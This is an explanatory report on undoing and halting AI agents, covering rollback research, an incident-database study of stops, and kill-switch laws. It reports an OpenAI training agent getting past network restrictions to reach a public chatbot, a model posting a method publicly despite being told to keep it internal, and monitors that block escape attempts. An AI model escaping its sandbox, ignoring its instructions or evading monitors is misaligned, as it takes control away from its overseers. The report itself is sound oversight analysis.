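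Going back partway can be better than starting again, as one task shows. An agent had to repair a software library, then catalogue a set of image files without changing six deliberately faulty ones. The catalogue program, run with the wrong setting, overwrote those six. An agent that carried on could not recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted recovered them each time but lost its repairs, and it failed the task in all 26 restarts. An agent that rewound to just before the cataloguing step kept its repairs, recovered the files and finished the task.

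Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, apply the same idea to running cloud services. When a service breaks, one agent detects the failure, a second diagnoses it and a third attempts a repair. The system measures the severity of the problem before and after the attempt:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

The severity μ is calculated from the number of active alerts (A), broken service commitments (V) and unhealthy machines (L), with weights w that set their relative importance. If a repair leaves μ higher than before, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. In one example, a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

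STRATUS refuses any action it doesn't know how to undo, or replaces it with one it does. For instance, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in a standard test, and the best competing agent solved 6. Both prototypes gained much more from restoring the earlier state than from further attempts alone:

| After a failed attempt | AgentRewind, 82 tasks | STRATUS, 13 problems |
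|---|---|---|
| Give up | Not tested | 15.4% |
| Carry on from the changed state | 62.2% | 23.1% |
| Restore the earlier state and try again | 87.8% | 69.2% |

Chen and colleagues prove that STRATUS never leaves a service worse off than before, but the proof assumes that every undo works perfectly. It also covers only the states before and after each attempt. While the severity was 30, the service's customers would have had a worse outage, and restoring the machines would not have recovered the time they lost.

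### When several agents change the same thing

STRATUS also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time. Without that condition, undoing one agent's work can destroy another's.

Suppose the supplier has 100 boxes of gloves in stock. Agent A saves a checkpoint and then reserves 40, which leaves 60. Agent B reserves 30 for another clinic, which leaves 30. A's order then fails. If A restores the stock figure from its checkpoint, the record will show 100 boxes available, and B's reservation will be lost. If A instead adds back the 40 boxes it reserved, the record will correctly show 70. Compensation is safer than restoration here because it reverses only A's change.

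Releasing A's boxes doesn't undo everything that followed from A's reservation. Before the release, a third clinic might have asked for 50 boxes, seen only 30 available and bought its gloves elsewhere. Sagas allow this because they let other transactions run between their steps.

STRATUS avoids such conflicts with a lock, which stops other agents from making changes until the current repair has finished or the undo agent has reversed it. A repair can contain at most 20 commands, so other agents don't wait indefinitely. The lock works inside one company's systems, but the hospital cannot lock the supplier's warehouse while its own agent works, so it has to rely on compensation. SagaLLM's record of dependencies would help identify which other bookings or orders depended on the failed one, as long as every agent involved wrote to the same record.

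### How a restored agent can repeat an action

Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat an action it has already taken. Suppose a supplier's agent saves a checkpoint, charges a clinic $500 and then crashes. The orchestrating program restores the checkpoint, which has no record of the charge, so the agent charges the clinic again.

Ordinary software guards against duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a reference number that the program attaches to a request. If the program repeats the request, the bank recognises the number and ignores the duplicate. But an agent's model generates each request anew, so after the agent is restored to an earlier state, it may write a different reference number for the same payment. The bank then treats the two requests as separate payments. Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the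 hardware can still change the model's output.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, confirmed the problem with a simulated bank. All 10 runs that restored a checkpoint after a payment produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the 10 runs without a restoration. This shows that restoration caused the duplicates, but not how often they occur in practice, because every restoration was timed for the worst moment. They also found reports of repeated or stale actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would take effect exactly once. Users of the code editor Cursor reported that undoing one agent's changes also reversed the work of unrelated agents.

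Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can also bring back permissions. If a manager gives an agent a single-use approval, a checkpoint saved before the agent uses it will still contain the unused approval. After the agent is restored, a service that checks only the manager's digital signature will accept the approval a second time. In the tests, a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every repeat. The same precaution works for permissions revoked after the checkpoint, because the service's list isn't part of the agent's state and restoring the agent doesn't change it.

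#### A log of released effects

ACRFence's remedy for repeated actions is a log, stored outside the agent, of every irreversible action that the agent has sent out. After a restoration, a small language model compares each new request with the log:

- If the request has the same purpose as a logged one, the agent receives the earlier response and nothing goes out.
- If it differs in substance, such as in the recipient or the amount, the program blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
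- If it relies on an approval that the agent has already used, the program tells the agent so.

The comparison has to ignore details that change from run to run, such as reference numbers and times. The clinic pays twice if the comparison misses a match. A false match may lead the agent to report that it has placed a second, genuine order when it has not. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested how often either error happens.

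*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, replaces the language model's judgement with an exact check. In the paper's example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The school approves the purchase, and the agent authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores an earlier checkpoint to look at a second supplier. If the orchestrating program checks only the restored state, it might let the agent pay the second supplier too.

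The program therefore consults a record that the agent cannot modify. The record lists what the program has already authorised, which requests refer to the same real action, and which results the task still requires. The checker uses this record to find every safe way to continue or prove that there is none. If the restored agent asks for approval again, the program reuses the original approval.

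The method can reject a combination of plans that are each safe on their own. Suppose a company normally requires approval before deploying a software update, but in an emergency lets staff deploy first and file a report afterwards. A merged plan has to keep both routes open. If it allows deployment first, the normal route can no longer get its approval in time. If it blocks deployment until approval, the emergency route is impossible, so the checker rejects the combination.

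Zheng and colleagues also handle requests that are under way during a restoration by checking each one entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones. They verified the core of the method with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The guarantee holds only if every tool request passes through the orchestrating program and that program can list the possible requests in advance. These conditions are realistic for a purchasing procedure with fixed steps, but much harder to meet for an agent that writes and runs its own code.

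*Resume Means Resume* (2026) specifies what any framework must preserve when it pauses and resumes an agent, tests five frameworks against that standard, and provides a fix.

### What the tests leave out

If the connection fails just after an agent sends a payment, even a good log shows only the request, not whether the bank acted on it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by running each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault that let the remote service complete an action but lost the confirmation.

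Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks when there was no fault, but they recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could complete. Newer commercial models also did worse at recovering than at completing the tasks normally.

When the agents simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53.3% of trials. Adding idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because three of the 12 services recognised the keys. Those three had no duplicates. The hospital can attach a reference number to every order, but it needs the supplier's software to check for repeats.

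Ordinary agent benchmarks would miss these duplicates because they check whether the agent reached its goal, and an agent that pays twice still reaches it. Many also run in environments that researchers can reset and replay at will, which makes undoing actions look easier than it is. AgentRewind's results come from tasks whose important effects are all in files. In a second set of STRATUS tests, the agents solved eight problems by restarting the broken components, which worked only because the simulated faults did not survive a restart.

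*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments between tasks, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". It finds much more work on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it. The survey covers published research, not products, so companies may have built recovery tools that it doesn't include.

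Tests of compensation are even rarer. UndoBench has a category for faults that occur while an agent is compensating for an earlier action, such as a refund that fails halfway, but its experiments do not cover that stage. The prototypes' tests also leave out the people affected by the agent's actions, such as a supplier who disputes a restocking fee or a customer who has already acted on a mistaken email.

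## What happened when people tried to stop real systems

Perez searched the AI Incident Database for evidence of how often people manage to halt a system that is already doing harm outside a laboratory. Controlled tests cannot show this, although they can show whether an agent recovers from a planted fault. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit group, maintains the database, which is a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses.

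### What halted harmful systems

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the other 1,400. Neither model saw the other's answers. For each incident, the models read a summary and up to eight reports, then recorded what had stopped the system and what could have stopped it. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

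In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

| What brought the system to a halt | Stops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016, within a day of the bot's first racist posts. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX in the country after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. A Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

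The last row of the table counts only cut-offs that were triggered inside the running system, so it does not measure how often kill switches worked. Microsoft's staff, for example, needed some technical means to take Tay offline, but the study classes that stop as a company's decision. The figures therefore show who or what triggered each stop, but very little about the equipment that carried it out.

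The study's definition of a stop is also hard to apply. In 2016, a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study records no stop, because the harm was already complete. Two years later, Uber suspended its tests of self-driving cars after one of them killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The study records this as a stop, although Uber, like the mall, withdrew its machines after the injury.

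### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez next asked what could have stopped the 972 systems that kept running. All of them could have been stopped in principle. In 340 cases, somebody had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, nobody had a way to stop it, because legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

American courts used COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, in bail and sentencing decisions for years while critics documented its errors and racial skew, but no institution had the job or the authority to review and suspend it. In a 2016 Tesla crash, the technology was inadequate. The car's cameras could not tell a white trailer from a bright sky, so its software detected no hazard, and the driver died.

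The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots among these agentic systems, but not automatic emergency braking. The study's published rates and counts give this breakdown, in which "assistive" systems are those that help a person decide:

| Outcome | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
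| Not stopped: a stop was available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Not stopped: authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Not stopped: technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

In 30 of the 35 cases where an agentic system lacked a stop, the missing element was technology. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents, which is too few to say much about a system like the hospital's.

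Of the 82 agentic systems that nobody halted, 47 had a stop that somebody could have used. The coding may have inflated that count. The two models disagreed over whether a stop was unused or absent in 273 of the 972 cases, and Perez counted the stop as available when no other rule settled it. Even so, more switches would not have helped in many of these incidents.

People halted 32% of the agentic systems and 18% of the non-agentic ones. After controlling for the type of harm, agentic systems had about three times the odds of being halted. Perez cannot tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines' failures are more dangerous.

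Only two of the 1,213 incidents were recorded as a system resisting a stop, and neither is good evidence of an agent protecting itself. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, which a car might do simply because it has misread the situation. The other incident was Grok's repeated posts about South Africa in May 2025, which xAI traced to an unauthorised change in the chatbot's instructions. The snapshot predates the Hugging Face incident.

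### How far to trust the coding

The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped a system in 80% of the retained incidents, and about whether a stop was feasible in 60%. When most of the right answers are "no stop", two careless coders would often agree too. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for the question of what stopped the system, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of cases. It was 0.32 for feasibility. Perez points out that kappa understates agreement when one answer dominates, as one does here. Still, kappa had reached 0.77 in the final pilot for what stopped the system, so the rules worked less well on the full set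 than on the trial sample.

Despite these doubts, the 80% figure holds up as a description of the database. Perez decided in advance how to settle disagreements between the models, and resolved doubtful cases against the study's own thesis. Resolving them the other way raises the share of incidents with no stop to 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share is 83%. But both models can make the same mistake. Perez reviewed 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen from the harder and more serious ones, and 5 needed correcting.

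The finding about authority is much less robust. Under a coding rule, both models had to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a case of missing authority. The reasoning was that the main things missing were a legal duty for platforms to remove the material and a remedy for victims that worked across borders. But no technology can reliably screen such content in advance, a limit noted in the same coding rules, so someone else could reasonably classify these cases as technical.

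Both models cited the deepfake rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. The share of absent stops that come down to authority depends on what one does with them:

| Treatment of the 249 cases | Calculation | Share due to missing authority |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as missing authority, as published | 506 / 632 | 80% |
| Leave them out | 257 / 383 | 67% |
| Count them as missing technology | 257 / 632 | 41% |

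Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice, but tests only a smaller change, which affects the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement between the models. That change lowers the share to 68% at the lowest. Authority is probably the most common gap for harms such as biased scoring, but whether it is the most common overall depends on how one classifies deepfakes.

### OpenAI's training run of September 2026

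One of OpenAI's training runs went wrong on September 20, 2026, and continued for hours even though OpenAI had an early warning and the technology and authority to stop it. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the run was training an agent to search for information in an offline copy of the web. The agent got past the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

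| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert |
| 3 minutes after the alert | A human reviewer acknowledged it |
| About 2.5 hours later | Staff shut the run down by hand |
| Afterwards | OpenAI paused other work with its most capable models |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumed training |

The long delay came from people waiting for an automatic stop. NDTV quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run failed to stop automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". An automatic stop that does not work may be worse than none, because staff who expect it to work can take its failure to trigger as a sign that nothing serious has happened.

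Press descriptions of OpenAI's monitoring rule, which dated from August, contain the same ambiguity. In August, Fortune (2026) said staff had to pause a run unless they cleared the alert within 30 minutes. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, which would mean staff only had to wait for the run to stop. We cannot tell from the articles what the reviewer believed that day, but a rule that people can read both ways makes this kind of delay more likely.

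On either reading, the run should have paused about 45 minutes after the breach, but it continued for roughly two more hours. If the reviewer had been able to order a stop when they acknowledged the alert, and the order had taken the 35 seconds that Control Room now allows, the run would have ended within 19 minutes. Without that order, a faster switch would have made little difference.

#### The pause that followed

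Stopping the run did not show that other runs were safe. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring worked as assumed, but the model did reach the internet, and other runs depended on similar restrictions. OpenAI therefore paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

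The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives October 1 as the date training resumed, which is 11 days after the September 20 incident. But IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided on the wider pause. The 11 days may therefore count from the incident, and the wider pause may have been a little shorter.

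OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further by attacking it. In those tests, AI agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, and OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training. It reported that the tests had found no easy route to the internet that would also have escaped its monitors. These flaws are the best argument for the wider pause, because closing only the original gap would have left them in place.

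OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, although the training process had correctly penalised its behaviour. On September 28, during the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such frontier training run. The paper concedes that safety cases for AI cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

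### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the September incident, OpenAI's staff could identify the faulty run and halt only that run. Three months earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic could not separate them from other users.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public |
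| June 12 | The Commerce Department issued its order, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone |
| June 26 | The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Anthropic began to restore access to Fable 5 |
| July 1 | Fable 5 was available worldwide again |

The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic. An online service can block whole countries by network address, but it cannot use an address to tell a French researcher in Boston from an American colleague. To block only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, and Perez cites an Axios report that the company had only 90 minutes to take Fable down.

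#### The two sides' arguments

The government cited national security and a demonstrated method for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, attributes the order to fear that attackers could use Mythos to find and exploit weaknesses in other computer systems. But the government did not publish the order or its legal basis, or disclose any specific national security finding.

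Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's strongest point, if it is correct, is the one about comparable models, because an attacker who lost Fable could have switched to a rival. The absence of demonstrated harm is a weaker defence, because the model had been out for only three days and a cyberattack can take much longer to discover. Regulators sometimes act on preliminary evidence, as they did when they grounded the 737 MAX, though two aircraft had already crashed by then. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal prevented any harm.

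#### The staged return

The government checked Anthropic's new classifier before full access returned. Perez considers this sequence a good model for ending a stop: withdraw the system, repair the fault, verify the repair, then reopen in stages. No statute required any of these steps. The check was also limited in scope, because a classifier trained against one known bypass may not block another.

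Customers, who had no part in the dispute, lost the models for up to 19 days. British users lost access without warning, according to Mondaq, and had little prospect of compensation. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits and exclude its liability for the consequences. Running the model in a British data centre would not have helped, because the provider could still have disconnected it from abroad.

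Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent enrols new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous. Mondaq advises preparing a second provider or a manual procedure, and considering older models, which are often adequate and less likely to attract a government order. For the hospital, that means testing a version of its purchasing agent that uses another developer's model, since rolling back to the usual baseline fails if that baseline needs a model that has been withdrawn.

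In the same weeks, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. Waiting for a new model probably disrupted customers much less than losing Fable, which some users had already begun to rely on.

### Stopping only one function

Some systems allow a narrower stop. For example, if a driverless taxi company found that its cars sometimes drove into construction closures on freeways, it could suspend freeway rides and keep serving city streets. Regulators can also target a single activity. Perez cites California's 2021 suspension of Pony.ai's permit to test cars without drivers.

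The taxi company could stop freeway driving alone only if its software already distinguished freeways from other roads. Anthropic had no equivalent record of nationality. An operator can halt only the categories of activity that its system can tell apart, so it has to build in the useful distinctions before an emergency. For the hospital's agent, these might be supplier, ward, product type and order size.

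A partial stop is safe only if the fault lies within the part that stops. City streets also have construction closures and police, so suspending just the freeway service made sense only if the problem was specific to freeways or less dangerous at lower speeds. A complete shutdown would also have had risks, because many passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

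### People who have a stop and do not use it

As with the 340 unused stops in the incident study, people also fail to use stop controls in much simpler settings. In the February 2026 escalator accident near Boston, anyone could have pressed the marked stop button without permission or training. The man fell shortly before five in the morning, and his shirt tightened around his throat as the steps pulled at it. The first call for help came about twenty minutes later, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21.

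Indifference explains only part of this. Two riders tried to help by pulling briefly at the man, but they moved on without using the button. Perez also cites research on camera footage of public conflicts, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten of them. People who want to help may do the first thing that occurs to them, and pressing an emergency stop is unlikely to occur first to someone who has never done it.

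Training people to stop a system does not reliably make them do it. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing, climb away and try again if the aircraft's speed, path or rate of descent is outside set limits at a certain height above the runway. Pilots know this rule and practise the manoeuvre, called a go-around. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation research group, found that crews go around in only about 3% of these unstable approaches.

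Most of those landings end safely, and each one gives the pilot another reason to think the rule is too cautious. A go-around also delays everyone on board, uses fuel and is demanding to fly. The 3% figure therefore measures how often crews follow the rule, not how often they misjudge the danger. Some crews may be right that they can land safely, but a crew about to land badly has had much the same past experience as one about to land well.

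People who supervise AI systems face similar pressure. If 11 out of 12 alerts are false, as in the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, a reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right most of the time. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the agents' main activity at Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop anything.

An operator can depend less on a reviewer's willingness to stop a suspect job by having the job pause automatically, either when the alert arrives or when a short deadline passes without anyone acting. A named person then has to take responsibility for restarting it. OpenAI's staff had expected something close to this in September 2026. It would have worked better if the company had tested the automatic pause beforehand and told reviewers to stop the run themselves if the pause failed. Where pausing could hurt someone, as in an aircraft about to land, a person has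 to decide whether to pause.

### Stops that leave no record

Incident databases often miss successful stops because a successful stop prevents the event that would have been recorded. Fortune describes a tool at Anthropic that scans a model's actions as it works, blocks any that look like attempts to escape or exploit its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. If the tool works, no outsider is harmed and journalists have no reason to report the stop.

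The size of this bias could be large. Let s be the true share of incidents that somebody stops, a the chance that a stopped incident reaches the database, and b the chance that an unstopped one does. The share of stops in the database is then

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

If people stopped 500 of 1,000 dangerous incidents, and the database captured 10% of those and 40% of the others, it would contain 50 stopped incidents and 200 unstopped ones, a stop rate of 20%. That matches the rate in the incident study, but the true rate in this example is 50%. Nobody knows the real capture rates. The database accepts near misses, so it includes some averted harms, but it does not label them consistently enough to count.

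The same bias affects the comparison between kinds of stop. A court order or government ban is public and attracts reporters, while an automatic cut-off that works in time may be recorded only in a company's log. Relative to other kinds of stop, technical cut-offs are therefore probably more common than 32 in 241. The database is also skewed towards recent and visible harms. Half of its incidents date from 2024 or later, and deepfakes attract more coverage than failures inside a company.

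Companies sometimes disclose stops that outsiders would not have noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that it had paused internal access to its model for long-running tasks and had restored limited access several weeks earlier. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor. The replays could not reproduce the original events exactly, and OpenAI made all of these judgements itself.

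The disclosure describes a small harm that the pause could not reverse. The model had been told to share its result, a faster method of training a small language model, only inside the company, but it posted the method on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same challenge had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Incident databases probably would not have recorded this as a harm, but it shows on a small scale what happens when an agent publishes something more important.

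Detailed accounts like these are better evidence of how stops fail than of how often they fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that staff can wait for an automatic stop that never comes, or that a company may have to cut off everyone because it cannot identify a few users. Estimating a rate also requires a record of the uneventful cases. Aviation has such a record because flight recorders capture ordinary approaches as well as those that end badly, and the 3% figure comes from that data. For AI systems, the equivalent would be a log of every alert and every stop, including false alarms, with the time each stage took. Developers already hold much of this information but rarely publish it.

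## What laws and company commitments require

Few laws oblige a company to be able to halt its AI systems. Perez examined 40 laws, technical standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law and a California statute on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean statute provide for halting a system while it runs. The others restrict a service or its use. The California statute, for instance, gives a developer 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

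The figure of seven in 40 covers only laws written for AI. Perez left out vehicle codes and other laws on older activities that now use AI, although regulators can use some of these laws to stop systems such as driverless cars. However, several of the laws Perez counted are not yet in force.

The table compares three of the binding laws with three nonbinding texts. One is a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Another is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The third is the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that two members of the US House introduced in July 2026.

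| Text | What must be stoppable | Who may order a stop | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | The person overseeing the system, or the organisation using it | Reason to think that even proper use may present a risk |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Information services that use AI or similar technology | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
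| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | AI systems | The developer, the provider or a state authority | A serious incident |
| NIST framework, item MANAGE 2.4 | Any AI system | Whoever the organisation makes responsible | Results that do not fit the intended use |
| SB 1047 | Training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controls | The developer | Conditions that the developer sets in advance |
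| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest commercial systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A finding that a defined incident has occurred |

### What a company must be able to halt

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, the company that puts it on the market, to build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe state. High-risk systems include AI for hiring and credit scoring and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital's diagnostic system would probably be high-risk, but an AI purchasing agent probably would not.

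Under the Act's original timetable, the requirements for most high-risk systems would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A buyer therefore has to check which date applies to a system before relying on the Act's requirement for a stop button.

The duty can also fall to a company that is poorly placed to carry it out. A software firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer may still be running the model on its own servers, but it now owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help. Perez notes that the Act intends this help mainly for the paperwork needed to approve the system, not for stopping it.

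Korea's statute has a similar gap. The science minister may recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown into their services, but cannot require it. But once lives are in imminent danger, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to, and a company that never built a shutdown could presumably argue that this is good cause.

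NIST's item, the broadest of the six, recommends that organisations have mechanisms "in place and applied" to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system. The hospital could follow it for its purchasing agent but would face no penalty for ignoring it.

SB 1047 was more exact, and would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training, the model itself, and every derivative under the developer's control. The limit to derivatives under the developer's control excluded copies that other people had downloaded. Developers that published their weights could not have complied without this exclusion, but it would have allowed a dangerous copy on someone else's computer to keep running. The bill partly addressed this gap by also requiring operators of large computing clusters to have a shutdown capability, which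 could have stopped some copies running on rented machines.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the company runs it, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that only published its weights for download would probably not be covered. One that both hosted a model and published its weights would have to maintain a shutdown capability, but the bill has no rule for the downloaded copies. It only directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider how companies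 release their weights when revising the definitions each year.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

The EU AI Act requires a stop button and leaves the decision to press it to the overseer, not to a public authority. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must also suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. The provider writes those instructions, and Perez points out that deployers cannot inspect the model. A hospital might therefore have no reason to suspend a faulty diagnostic system until it had misdiagnosed someone.

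European regulators have slower powers, which suit a defective product better than an agent that is quickly doing damage. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and must set a deadline of no more than 15 working days. A recall can include disabling the system. For general-purpose models, such as the language models that most agents run on, the European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

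Under Vietnam's law, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension themselves. Perez considers this division of responsibility the most complete of any national law in the survey. Korea's law, by contrast, gives its power to every central agency, so no particular agency has to be ready to use it.

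California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring. If anyone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority the power to halt the model in response to these warning signs.

The AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to act if any of these had occurred outside structured testing:

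- A system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It behaved in a way that nobody intended and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions without permission.

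The last condition has no minimum level of harm, so a minor lapse could qualify. The main limit on the government is then the requirement that its order be proportionate. But under the bill's text, the secretary must also find that an incident has already happened, whereas a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, describes orders against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text mentions a "credible risk" only in a list of matters for the secretary to consider when writing rules.

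The exception for testing might also have excluded the incident that built support for the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach of Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached another company's servers. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI was offering the model to others, which is a condition for the bill to apply.

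### When operation may resume

None of the six texts sets conditions for restarting a system. Vietnam's comes closest, because the authorities can order a reassessment.

An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The Act sets no test for whether a company has repaired the fault and no deadline for the government to inspect the repair.

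The bill makes a later restart easier by requiring the company to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the recorded data on how it has been running). A full version would also include the instructions, filters and stored memory. The bill also lists moving services to "an earlier version" among the measures for the secretary to consider, but this would help only if the company had kept and tested one.

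The PAUSE Act, a failed California bill, included a rule for when a chatbot could resume. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do. That rule works for one conversation because a moderator can read everything relevant, but resuming a model with millions of users would also require testing the repair.

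### Where the American proposals stand

As of November 26, 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. He becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The AI Emergency Button Act, from Senator John Kennedy, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Kennedy said that the companies, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16 he asked the Senate to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, which a single objection blocks. Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.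 The Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way. On September 24, Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

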